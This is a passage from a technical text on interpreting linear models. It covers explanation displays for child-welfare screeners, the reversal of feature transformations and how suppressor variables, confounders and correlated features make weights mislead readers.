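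Nineteen social workers and supervisors took part over a year. In the first trial, three teams reviewed past cases using the information screeners normally get, such as the ages of the people involved and a written description of the possible abuse, along with the model's score but no explanation of it. They tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own judgement, and one team said they wished they knew how the model had reached it. The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool with several displays, one of which listed each feature's contribution to the score, computed with a method called SHAP. For a linear model whose features SHAP treats as independent, this contribution is the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the feature's average, the same quantity Rousseeuw uses.

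Twelve data and social scientists tested Sibyl first, followed by 13 screeners. The case descriptions were real, with the names changed, and the feature values were synthetic. Screeners found the list of contributions helpful in 92 per cent of the cases they analysed, and no other display helpful in more than about 20 per cent. However, they had trouble with the features in the list.

Some of the trouble came from wording. The original display showed a yes/no feature as a statement marked true or false, such as "child has siblings: false", which takes a moment to understand. The final version uses "child does not have siblings". "Positive contribution" was also confusing because it meant a higher risk, so the researchers switched to the screeners' existing terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors".

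Engineering caused a different problem because the model had both a numerical feature for the child's age and a set of yes/no features for age bands, such as less than one year old. An age band could therefore contribute a lot to a score while the age itself contributed nothing. A second display let screeners change feature values to see how the score changed, but they could change a child's age without changing the age band. The researchers fixed the list by merging the yes/no features into one category and adding up their contributions.

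Better wording did not help with features that seemed like they shouldn't affect the risk. One participant noticed that two parents with missing dates of birth counted as a large reduction in risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". The feature is readable and understandable but not meaningful, though it may still be predictive. Perhaps the agency lacks dates of birth mainly for parents it has never dealt with before, so the feature would be a proxy for a short history with the agency. This is a guess, and the screener could not check it from the display.

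The evidence that features caused most of the confusion and distrust comes mainly from what participants said and what the researchers saw over the year. When screeners wrote down why they trusted the model less in a particular case, only 12 answers gave a usable reason. Three said that the model had missed a key fact, two said that it gave a factor the wrong importance, two mentioned confusing information, and three disagreed with the score. The project also had no second model with the same features to show whether a different type of model would have confused people more. It shows that plain-English features chosen by hand can leave experts puzzled, but it doesn't establish what share of the difficulty was due to features, and it didn't measure whether the confusion led to worse decisions.

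### Undoing transformations for display

The features shown to readers can differ from those the model calculates with. If software standardised an income before training, it can convert the value back to euros for the loan officer. How much of the original feature can be recovered this way depends on the transformation. The table covers the eight transformations of the lender's records.

| Transformation | What the reader loses | What a display can restore |
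|---|---|---|
| Count | When the late payments happened and how late they were | The list of instalments, next to the count |
| Ratio | Whether debts are high or income is low | Both amounts, but no separate contribution for each |
| Logarithm | A familiar unit, and a fixed effect per euro | The amount in euros and its contribution, but no weight per euro |
| Standardised value | A familiar unit | The amount, the contribution and a weight per euro |
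| One-hot code | Natural wording | One category, with the contributions of its yes/no features added up |
| Bin | Differences within a band | The exact age, with the contribution of its band |
| Time-series summary | How the balance moved during the year | The twelve balances, next to their average |
| Principal component | Any obvious meaning | The original inputs, each with a weight and a contribution |

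Undoing a scale is harmless because scaling is itself linear. A standardised value is (x − m)/s, where m is the average and s the standard deviation, so

w × (x − m)/s = (w/s) × x − w × m/s

The weight per euro is w/s, and the last term is a constant that the intercept can absorb. Suppose the lender's model gives standardised income a weight of −0.5. With a standard deviation of €20,000, this equals −0.025 per thousand euros at every level of income. The applicant earns €4,000 more than the average, so the contribution is −0.1 in either version, as long as the display still measures income from the average. If income were measured from zero, the contribution would be −1.0 and the difference would move to the intercept.

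The weight on a logarithm can't be converted this way. If the natural logarithm of income has a weight of −0.8, a raise from €20,000 to €30,000 lowers the score by 0.32, but a raise from €100,000 to €110,000 lowers it by only 0.08. The display can show "income: €40,000" with the correct contribution, but a reader who sees −0.8 next to an amount in euros will look for a fixed effect per euro, and there isn't one. The weight describes proportional changes, so doubling an income always lowers the score by 0.55. The baseline shifts as well. For two borrowers who earn €20,000 and €80,000, the average income is €50,000, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to €40,000. Someone with the average income would therefore get a nonzero contribution, which looks like a mistake if the display is labeled as measuring from the average.

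Bins also mislead people about how a feature's contribution changes with its value. Suppose that the age band from 30 to 39 has a weight of 0.3 and the band from 40 to 49 a weight of −0.1. For a 34-year-old applicant, the contribution of age stays at 0.3 until the fortieth birthday, when it falls by 0.4. A display that says "age 34: +0.3" is correct, but it suggests that a year more or less would change the contribution slightly. The display needs to give the limits of the band.

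Binning a feature helps readers when the limits of the bins mean something to them. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* calls binned features useless for interpretation, but Zytek and colleagues found that the child-welfare screeners often referred to the model's age bands, which followed stages of development such as infant, toddler and teenager. The same researchers contrast dividing a forest into ecological zones, such as foothills and subalpine, with dividing it into equal steps of elevation, such as 2,525 to 3,192 metres.

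Whether a person can understand a feature is a separate matter from whether software can undo it. In a linear model, the principal component is one of the easiest of the eight features to undo, because it is only a weighted sum of other features. Yet it looked like the least interpretable, and Zytek and colleagues class such features as unreadable without an explanation of which inputs they came from. If the lender's component has a weight of −0.5, its proportions of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.53 become weights of −0.30 on standardised income, −0.30 on savings and −0.265 on the credit limit. The applicant's contributions are then −0.06, +0.15 and +0.265, which sum to the component's contribution of +0.355. Averages over time split in the same way, but maxima and medians do not. The debt-to-income ratio doesn't split either, but few readers would want it to, since lenders already think in terms of that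 ratio.

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automatically converts features back into a form meant for people, and a test of whether such conversion helps. The researchers showed 94 people charts of feature contributions from models that predicted house prices and students' exam results. Each person saw one data set in the form the model used, with values such as −0.58 bedrooms, and the other in the form meant for people, and rated each chart's usefulness from 1 to 5.

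Among participants without experience in real estate, those who knew little about data gave the converted charts an average of 3.06 and the unconverted ones 2.40. Those who knew more about data preferred the unconverted charts, by 3.01 to 2.73. People who had worked in real estate rated the two versions of the house-price charts similarly, giving the converted charts 2.88 and the unconverted ones 2.72. One of them didn't know what "normalised" meant, which casts some doubt on classifying "normalised horsepower" as human-worded.

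These are ratings of usefulness, and people can misread a chart they find useful. The written comments are more informative. Of 23 non-specialists with little data experience who criticised the unconverted charts, 21 had trouble with the features or their values. Participants criticised the model itself in seven comments on the converted charts, for example by saying that an area's median income had too much influence on the predicted price. There was one such comment on the other charts.

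Converting features can also hide information. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer whose model raises the predicted risk of reoffending for black defendants. The developer could combine race with other inputs into a feature called "socioeconomic factors", which would hide race's contribution from anyone reading the display. Adding up the contributions of a one-hot code is safe because they all describe the same variable. Adding up contributions from different variables might make the display easier to read, but it can hide the information a reader most needs.

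### Replacing the engineered features

Another option is to discard the engineered features and train a different model to reproduce the original model's decisions. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018), in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, tried this at the Spanish bank BBVA, using 1,328 Mexican mortgages with 19 attributes each. As is usual in credit scoring, they computed four new features from the attributes, added age and economic level, and trained a logistic regression, which classified 77 per cent of the test loans correctly. They then generated a million artificial applicants at random, recorded the regression's decision on each, and trained a decision tree to reproduce those decisions from the original attributes.

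| Model | Inputs | Accuracy on test loans |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Engineered features | 0.77 |
| Decision tree copied from it | Original attributes | 0.71 (± 0.04 over 100 runs) |
| Logistic regression | Original attributes | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees | Original attributes | 0.79 |
| Decision tree copied from them | Original attributes | 0.74 (± 0.02 over 100 runs) |

The six-percentage-point gap is an uncertain estimate of how much performance a model loses by using understandable inputs. Of the 1,328 borrowers, 1,025 repaid, so a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is right 77 per cent of the time. The engineered model was no more accurate than that rule, and the copy was less accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure when most cases have the same outcome, and a measure of how well the models rank borrowers by risk might have given a different result. The test set was also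 small, about 266 loans, so six percentage points amount to about 16 borrowers.

Even if the figures were firmer, copying would do little for linear models. A logistic regression on the original attributes was about as accurate as the copied tree, without the copying step. Unceta and colleagues put no limit on the size of their trees, and a tree that reproduces a million decisions may have far too many branches for anyone to read. The copy does restore inputs that a loan officer recognises, which meets the requirement that Lipton's decomposability places on inputs. But the officer would be reading a different model, which sometimes disagrees with the original.

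### Recent measurements

One way to test whether people understand a feature is to check whether they agree on its value. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of automatic scoring for school tests, used this approach. In the study, a language model reads each student's answer and assigns values to features that are supposed to be understandable. Seven people did the same task for 50 pairs of answer and feature in each of three subject areas, without seeing the model's values. The comparison shows whether people agree with the model and, more fundamentally, with each other. If they disagree about a feature's value in the same answer, they don't share an understanding of the feature, however plain its name is. This test suits features that rest on judgement. People would easily agree on a count of late payments, because whoever wrote the rule would already have settled what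 counts as late.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three specialists read 54 descriptions of how language models play the board game Diplomacy and judged whether they could apply each one easily and unambiguously to new examples. Automatic scores matched their judgments 85 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the method. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) treats understandability as a consideration in choosing features for tabular data, before there is a model to explain.

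Asking language models for ratings is much cheaper than recruiting people. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated formulas and their verbal explanations from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. The models could distinguish sound explanations from fluent ones with faulty biochemistry, but the paper warns that they don't replace laboratory expertise. Most other work of this kind rates the names given to features inside neural networks. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that, on 150 examples, a language model agreed with human raters about as well as two humans agreed with each other, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) also checked its automatic ratings against people. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the rating procedure.

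Language models also write features now, and readers may not understand these features even though they have English names. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) calls its features interpretable because they correspond to human-readable concepts, and uses SHAP to show that many of them rank among the most influential in the model. This influence is evidence that the features are predictive, but it takes a separate test to find out whether readers understand them or find them meaningful.

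A language model can explain terms like "normalised" and "logarithm", so it may also rate a feature as clear when that feature would confuse an estate agent or a social worker. Agreement with the annotators in these studies doesn't rule this out, because the annotators were often researchers or specialists themselves. Ratings of the lender's features would have to come from loan officers, or from a model whose ratings had been checked against theirs.

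## What a weight says about its feature

Suppose loan officers understand every feature in the lender's model, and the lender trained it on so many loans that chance did not affect the weights. (With fewer loans, near-duplicate features would also make the weights unstable.) The officers can then rely on the weights, but they may still mistake a fact about the formula for a fact about borrowers or about what causes default.

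### With all other features held fixed

A weight is how much the score changes when its feature rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. This is true of any linear model, even one that predicts badly. But the weight's meaning depends on what one unit is and what it means for the other features to stay the same, and the modeller's choices determine both.

Changing a feature's unit changes its weight, as with the debt ratio written as a percentage. Standardisation seems to solve this by giving every feature the same unit, one standard deviation. The new weight is the old one times the standard deviation. With invented standard deviations, the lender's weights become:

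| Feature | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight after standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Years in current job | −0.5 | 5 | −2.5 |

Standardising the features reverses the order of the weights by size. Debt goes from the largest weight to the smallest, although every prediction stays the same. The standardised weights show how much each feature separates this lender's customers from one another. At another lender, where debt ratios have a standard deviation of 1.0, the same formula would give debt a standardised weight of 2.0 and move it ahead of late payments. A standard deviation is also an artificial unit for yes/no features, because it is at most 0.5 and a customer can't move halfway from employed to retired.

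One-hot codes have a different problem, because each weight measures the difference between its category and the one the modeller left out. Suppose the lender leaves out "employed" and gets weights of +0.6 for self-employed and −0.2 for retired applicants. If the lender leaves out "self-employed" instead, the weights are −0.6 for employed and −0.8 for retired, and the intercept rises by 0.6. Every applicant keeps the same score, but a reader who skips small weights would ignore retirement in the first version and study it in the second. The same applies to credit scores built on bins, such as FICO's, where the weight on a range of late payments depends on which range is the reference.

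### Features with shared ingredients

Sometimes no one can hold the other features fixed. Suppose a model contains both age and its square:

0.10 × age − 0.001 × age²

When a score includes 0.10 × age − 0.001 × age², the effect of getting a year older depends on both weights, because age and its square change together. Between 30 and 31, the first term adds 0.10 and the second subtracts 0.001 × (961 − 900), or 0.061, so the score rises by 0.039. Between 60 and 61, the second term subtracts 0.121, so the score falls by 0.021. The combined contribution rises until age 50 and then falls.

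Taken alone, the weight of 0.10 on age is roughly the effect of a year at age zero. The same curve has a weight of 0.02 on age if the modeller measures age from 40, and −0.02 if the modeller measures it from 60, so a reader can't rely even on the sign. Plotting the two terms as one curve, as people do with a GAM, avoids the problem.

Body-mass index, which is body mass in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, causes similar trouble when the model also includes body mass and height. If the weights are +0.10 on the index and −0.03 on each kilogram, an extra kilogram changes the score through both features. It raises the index by 0.39 for someone 1.60 metres tall and by 0.28 for someone 1.90 metres tall, so the shorter person's score goes up by 0.009 and the taller person's goes down by 0.002. Someone who looked only at the negative weight on body mass could wrongly conclude that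 an extra kilogram lowers both scores.

Including both a ratio and its denominator in a model is a less extreme case, since one can change while the other stays fixed, but the comparison is odd. In the lender's model, which also contained the debt-to-income ratio, income had a weight of +0.01 per thousand euros. If income rises from €40,000 to €50,000 and the ratio stays at 0.5, debts must rise from €20,000 to €25,000. The positive weight is therefore less surprising, because it describes people who both earn more and owe more.

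*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) examines whether language models store phrases like "pick up" as single units. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the ordinary preposition "up" from a model's internal activity, applied it to such phrases, and fitted a linear regression to predict its scores. One feature was the logarithm of c, the number of times a phrase occurs in a body of text. The other was the phrase's predictability, log(c/(v − c)), where v is the total number of times the verb occurs. In the first experiment, both features had negative weights for all four language models tested, so the more frequent or predictable the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the preposition.

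Houghton and colleagues correctly read each weight as an effect beyond that of the other feature, but c appears in both features. For a phrase to be more frequent and equally predictable, its verb must also occur more often without "up", in the same proportion. If only the phrase became more common, both features would rise. The regression also includes the product of the two features, so each weight applies when the other feature is at zero, which is its average because the researchers centred both features.

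In all these cases, a reader who wants to know how a change would affect the score should change the raw input and recompute every feature that depends on it. The child-welfare display failed to do this because it let screeners change a child's age but not the age band.

### When another feature reverses the sign

Even without shared ingredients, adding one feature can reverse the sign of another's weight, as in Lipton's example of flu vaccination and age. Invented counts for 2,000 people show how:

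| | Vaccinated | Fell ill | Not vaccinated | Fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Together | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

In a population where most vaccinated people are old, they can fall ill more often overall than unvaccinated people, even if they fall ill half as often as unvaccinated people of the same age group. If 82 of every 1,000 vaccinated people and 56 of every 1,000 unvaccinated people fall ill, a logistic regression whose only feature is vaccination gives it a weight of about +0.41, the logarithm of the odds ratio. Adding a yes/no feature for old age changes the weight on vaccination to about −0.8 and gives old age a weight of about +2.5.

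Multiplying every count by a thousand would leave both weights unchanged, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference between them. Each weight is also correct for its own model. A clinic that knows only whether people are vaccinated should expect more illness among the vaccinated, but if it also knows their ages, it should expect less illness among the vaccinated than among unvaccinated people of the same age. It is therefore a mistake to talk about "the" weight of vaccination, because a feature has a weight only within a particular model.

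### Features that cancel noise

Vaccination at least has some relation to illness. A feature can have a large weight and no relation to the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the brain signal s that researchers want to measure, mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the disturbance:

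x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

If the outcome is s, the best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which has weights of 1 and −1 and removes the heartbeat completely. The second sensor is a suppressor: it contains nothing about s, but its weight has the same magnitude as the first one's. Someone who treats the weights as a map of where the signal comes from would put half of it in the wrong place, and Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut. The two nonzero weights prove only that at least one of the sensors contains the signal.

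A suppressor's weight can be the largest in the model, and it can have either sign. In another of their examples, the first feature alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second alone has 0.04. Together they reach 0.92, and the best classifier gives the second feature twice the weight of the first. The weight shrinks if the suppressor measures the disturbance poorly. When x₂ contains the disturbance plus independent noise with nine times its variance, the best weight on x₂ is a tenth as large as the one on x₁. How misleading suppressors are in practice therefore depends on how accurately one feature measures the disturbance in another.

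Medicine has plenty of candidates. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict better by correcting for it, and age gets a weight. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, supply an example with numbers. A doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring their blood glucose, but they have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast:

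glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrates are the grams eaten at breakfast, and diabetes is 1 for the 15 per cent of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. What people eat has nothing to do with whether they are diabetic. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, as Martin and Haufe assume, Bayes' rule turns the equation into an exact logistic regression:

log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates

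For a glucose value of 130, the probability of diabetes is 99 per cent after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrates and below 0.1 per cent after one with 100 grams. This difference is right, because a large breakfast explains the high value. But a reader who sees a weight of −0.16 for carbohydrates could easily conclude that they protect against diabetes.

The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) considers a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. An accurate model gives sex a weight to correct for that difference, and a clinician may wrongly infer from the weight that sex affects the risk. The weight on sex in Rousseeuw's German loan model could have a similar origin, but this can't be determined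 from the weight alone. Sparse models don't avoid the problem, because the best predictions may require a suppressor, as Wilming and colleagues point out.

Feature engineering can sometimes produce a feature that is easier to interpret than the raw inputs, but somebody has to know the right correction first. If the modeller knows that each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises glucose by 0.4, "glucose minus 0.4 × carbohydrates" can replace both features. The new feature has a weight of 0.4, the predictions are unchanged, and a doctor can understand it as glucose corrected for breakfast.

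### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no such knowledge. A classifier computes a score from the features. They reverse the direction and ask how each feature varies with the score. For feature j, measured from its average, this means fitting

xⱼ = aⱼ × score + remainder

so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with the score gives Cov(xⱼ, score) = aⱼ × Var(score). The score is a weighted sum of the features, so its covariance with xⱼ is the sum of Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) × wₖ over all features k. Written for all the features at once:

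a = Cov(x)·w / Var(score)

Here Cov(x) is the table of covariances between features and w is the list of weights. The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on make up the activation pattern, which Haufe and colleagues prove is unique for a given model. People often leave out the division by the variance of the score because it rescales all entries equally.

In the heartbeat example, let s and d be independent, each with variance 1. Then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern's first entry is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and its second is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The weights (1, −1) therefore give the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first sensor contains the signal. For the breakfast model, the entry for carbohydrates is also exactly zero.

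If all features are uncorrelated, the pattern is each weight times its feature's variance, and the signs of the weights can be interpreted directly. "Whitening" the features, which means replacing them with uncorrelated mixtures before training, does not guarantee this. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) shows that the suppressor's weight is still nonzero after whitening in a two-feature example much like the heartbeat one. Of the methods considered, only partial regression, which subtracts from a feature what other features predict about it, removed the suppressor's influence.

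Recent work has extended patterns beyond linear models. A GAM can give a suppressor a curve that is far from flat, so Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, compute the covariance between each feature's curve and the score. In a model that predicts deaths from hospital records, they found features that predicted death on their own but hardly mattered in the model, features that had no relation to death but helped to cancel noise, and features that the model used in the opposite direction from their own association with death. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, handle single predictions by fitting a linear approximation around one case and converting its weights into a pattern using similar cases.

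Patterns are also limited, because in ordinary least-squares regression they contain only what a researcher would find by comparing each feature with the outcome separately, without any model. The regression's errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so a feature's covariance with the score equals its covariance with the outcome. Gjølbye and colleagues insist on using the model's output rather than the true outcome, because otherwise the explanation would be about the task and not the model, but in least-squares regression both give the same pattern.

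Looking at features separately also brings back the problem that adding age solved in the flu example. Vaccination has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.15 with old age, so its entry in the pattern is 0.25 × (−0.8) + 0.15 × 2.5, or about +0.18. This entry is positive, even though the weight is negative, because vaccinated people do fall ill more often. Routinely replacing weights with patterns would therefore correct the mistake about breakfast but introduce one about vaccines.

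Even the signs of patterns must be interpreted carefully. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the patterns' sizes because arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled, can affect the signs.

### Whether a model uses a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues distinguish two definitions of an important feature. By the first, a feature is important if it influences the model's decision, which for a linear model means it has a nonzero weight. The other definition requires a statistical relation to the outcome. The second sensor in the heartbeat example is important only by the first definition.

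Haufe and colleagues argue for requiring a statistical relation because the usual reasons for explaining a model depend on it. A doctor checking whether a model agrees with medical knowledge would see a weight on breakfast and might reject a model that is as good as it can be. A scientist looking for causes of a disease would waste time on a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for popular explanation methods and shows that most of them, like bare weights, give suppressors nonzero importance. Haufe and colleagues also doubt that a model "uses" a suppressor in the ordinary sense, since in the heartbeat example the score is statistically independent of x₂.

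The breakfast model makes their point about use easier to judge. If a patient eats 10 grams more carbohydrate and reports it, glucose rises by 4 on average, which adds 1.6 to the score, and the carbohydrate feature subtracts 1.6, so the score does not change. If the patient eats the same breakfast but reports 10 grams more, glucose does not change and the score falls by 1.6. The weight of −0.16 therefore gives the exact change in score when only the report changes, but not when the patient eats more.

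So weights are the right thing to read for questions about what the model computes. Someone who maintains the system needs to know that it depends on what patients report, and an activation pattern with a zero for carbohydrates would not show this. But a suppressor isn't always a weak point. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a model trained to cancel a disturbance doesn't necessarily perform worse on data without it. With no heartbeat, x₁ − x₂ is still s, but the model fails when the heartbeat is present and the second sensor is broken.

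Haufe and colleagues stress that the weights alone don't show whether a feature is a suppressor. The same weights that cancel noise in one data set would combine independent evidence in another whose features were unrelated to each other.

### What changing a feature would do

A causal reading goes further than both of these. It takes a weight as the effect of changing the feature in the real world. A statistical relation isn't enough for that, and *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025), which uses activation patterns to interpret a model of bone strength, says explicitly that they are not causal effects. The three readings can all disagree:

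| Feature | Weight | Relation to the outcome on its own | Effect of changing it on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination, with age in the model | −0.8 | Vaccinated people fall ill more often | Less illness, if people of the same age are otherwise alike |
| Carbohydrates, with glucose in the model | −0.16 | None | None |
| Glucose, with carbohydrates in the model | +0.4 | Diabetics have higher values | None, since diabetes raises glucose and not the reverse |

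Vaccination and carbohydrates both have negative weights, and each weight reflects a comparison between people who are alike in another feature. Age influences both who gets vaccinated and who falls ill, so comparing people of the same age keeps it from distorting the vaccination weight. The problem with the carbohydrate weight comes from comparing people with the same glucose value. Breakfast and diabetes both influence glucose, so among these people, those who ate less are more likely to be diabetic. Statisticians call a variable like age a confounder and one like glucose a collider.

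Martin and Haufe argue that modellers generally can't tell from data alone which of these situations they are in, and that someone has to supply knowledge about causes. Their method, cc-Shapley, modifies a common measure of feature importance, which averages how much a feature improves the prediction when added to different sets of other features. cc-Shapley treats the values of those other features as set from outside rather than observed. A glucose value set from outside gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the link between the two disappears and carbohydrates get zero importance. Glucose still counts as important because observing it is informative about diabetes, even though it is not a cause. In a diabetes example from Clark and colleagues, a high body-mass index appears to lower the risk under the usual calculation, and the causal version reverses this.

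cc-Shapley considers features together rather than one at a time, because some features are informative only in combination. If two features are each +1 or −1 with equal chances and the outcome is their product, neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. A linear model would need the product as an engineered feature. cc-Shapley also needs a diagram of what causes what, and it assumes that no hidden common causes are missing from the diagram. Any doctor can draw this diagram for glucose and breakfast, but probably nobody can draw one for the 461 features of the child-welfare model.

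The causal reading matters most when people act on a model's advice. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a bank whose software tells a rejected applicant which inputs to change. Following that advice can raise the applicant's score, as the weights imply, without making the applicant better able to repay. Lipton describes how this happens in American credit scoring, where people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and spending as much as before.

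## Weights on correlated features

Chance played no part in the flu example, but real data sets are limited, so chance affects the weights, especially when features are correlated. Feature engineering produces many correlated features. From a year of account balances, a lender can compute the average, the median, the minimum and the average of the last six months, all of which tend to be high for the same customers. Even if balances in different months were unrelated, the twelve-month average and the average of the latest eleven months would have a correlation of about 0.96. Transformations also produce correlated features. Among people whose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, age and its square have a correlation of 0.99.

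Strong linear dependence among features is called multicollinearity. It can occur even when no two features are close copies, for example when a model contains total debt along with mortgage, car loan and card debt, which nearly add up to the total.

Exact copies are the extreme case. If the lender enters the debt-to-income ratio twice, the score depends only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 50 and −48 all give the same predictions, so more data can't determine which pair is right. Near-copies have a single best pair of weights, but it depends entirely on the small differences between the copies.

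### How correlation inflates the variance of a weight

The size of the effect is easiest to derive for ordinary linear regression. Suppose there are N cases, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome y is a weighted sum of the features plus random errors with variance σ². To find the weight of one feature, first predict that feature from all the others by linear regression, and call the part that this prediction misses e. The feature's least-squares weight is the slope of the outcome against e:

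w = Σ e·y / Σ e²

If the features stay the same and only the errors in y change from sample to sample, the numerator has variance σ² × Σ e². Dividing by the square of the denominator gives

Var(w) = σ² / Σ e²

Let R² be the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. The unexplained part is 1 − R², so Σ e² = N(1 − R²), and

Var(w) = (σ² / N) × 1 / (1 − R²)

The fraction σ²/N is the variance that the weight would have if the feature were uncorrelated with the others. The factor 1/(1 − R²) is called the variance inflation factor. For two features with a correlation of 0.99, R² is 0.98 and the factor is about 50. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows about sevenfold, and the modeller would need about 50 times as many cases to bring it back down. A common rule of thumb treats factors above 10 as severe, which for two features means a correlation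 above about 0.95.

The inflation factor doesn't depend on the outcome, so a modeller can compute it before training the model. In logistic regression the formula is only approximate, because cases with probabilities near one half affect the weights more than other cases do. Nearly identical features still destabilise the weights in the same way.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* that the usual derivation of the variance formula assumes the true relationship is linear and the errors are unrelated to the features. Without that assumption, the choice of cases can add variance, so the formula gives a minimum for the variance.

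### A sign that depends on the fitting method

Suppose the lender wants to predict what share of a loan each borrower will repay on time, using the average balance of the last six months ("recent balance") and of the last twelve ("yearly balance"). Both features and the outcome are standardised. In this invented case, recent balance has a correlation of 0.50 with repayment, yearly balance has 0.45, and the two balances have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Least squares gives

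recent balance: (0.50 − 0.95 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.0725 / 0.0975 = 0.74

yearly balance: (0.45 − 0.95 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.95²) = −0.025 / 0.0975 = −0.26

Yearly balance has a negative weight even though borrowers with higher yearly balances repay more. If its correlation with repayment had been 0.48 instead of 0.45, its weight would have been +0.05, and the weight on the feature it is correlated with would have been 0.45.

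Ridge regression is a variant of least squares that penalises large weights. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and a number α sets its strength. For standardised features, this amounts to replacing each feature's variance of 1 with 1 + α in the formulas. With α = 0.1:

recent balance: (1.1 × 0.50 − 0.95 × 0.45) / (1.1² − 0.95²) = 0.40

yearly balance: (1.1 × 0.45 − 0.95 × 0.50) / (1.1² − 0.95²) = 0.07

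Yearly balance now has a positive weight, as it does for any α above about 0.056. The two models predict almost equally well. Least squares explains 25.6 per cent of the variance in repayment, and ridge explains 24.5 per cent.

The reason for the change of sign becomes clear when each weight is split into a part that the two features share and a part in which they differ:

shared part: (0.50 + 0.45) / (2 × 1.95) = 0.24

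difference: (0.50 − 0.45) / (2 × 0.05) = 0.50

The least-squares weights are 0.24 + 0.50 and 0.24 − 0.50. The two balances' correlations with repayment differ by only 0.05, but least squares divides this by 0.1, the variance of the difference between the balances, which is small because they are so alike. Ridge adds α to both eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, 1.95 and 0.05. This barely changes the shared part of the weights, which goes from 0.24 to 0.23, but reduces the 0.50 to 0.17.

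The negative weight can be meaningful if the sample is large enough. With 100 borrowers, each weight has a standard error of about 0.28, so a weight of −0.26 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 borrowers and the same correlations, the standard error is 0.03 and the negative sign is well established. The score equals 0.49 × recent balance + 0.26 × (recent balance − yearly balance), so a borrower scores higher for having a high balance and for having a rising one. Of two borrowers with the same recent balance, the one with the higher yearly balance has been running down their account. A loan officer could easily understand this, but would probably not see it in a list with the entry "yearly balance: −0.26".

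### Superconductors and glassy liquids

Sharma and colleagues study the same problem in physics, where researchers often fit linear models to find out which quantities matter. They set two conditions for interpreting weights. The weights should be statistically robust, meaning that a new sample from the same source would give similar weights. They should also be physically consistent, meaning that their signs and sizes make physical sense, so similar features should have similar weights and no weight should be enormous.

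They tested these conditions mainly on two data sets. One covers 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The model predicts this temperature from eight properties of the chemical elements in each material, such as atomic mass and atomic radius. Ten summaries of each property, including the mean, the geometric mean, the range and weighted versions of these, make 80 features, and the number of elements is the 81st. The other data set describes 40,000 particles in computer simulations of a glass-forming liquid. Here the model uses six properties of each particle's surroundings, such as density and energy, to predict how far the particle will move. Each property is averaged over ten distances, which makes 60 features.

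Using ten cases per feature, Sharma and colleagues fitted a least-squares model to each of 500 bootstrap samples (random samples drawn from the data with repetition). The standard deviations of the weights across samples were often at least as large as their averages, which violates statistical robustness. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the superconductor model, but its variance inflation factor was around 10,000, so correlation with other features made its standard error about 100 times as large. Some inflation factors in the liquid data were even larger.

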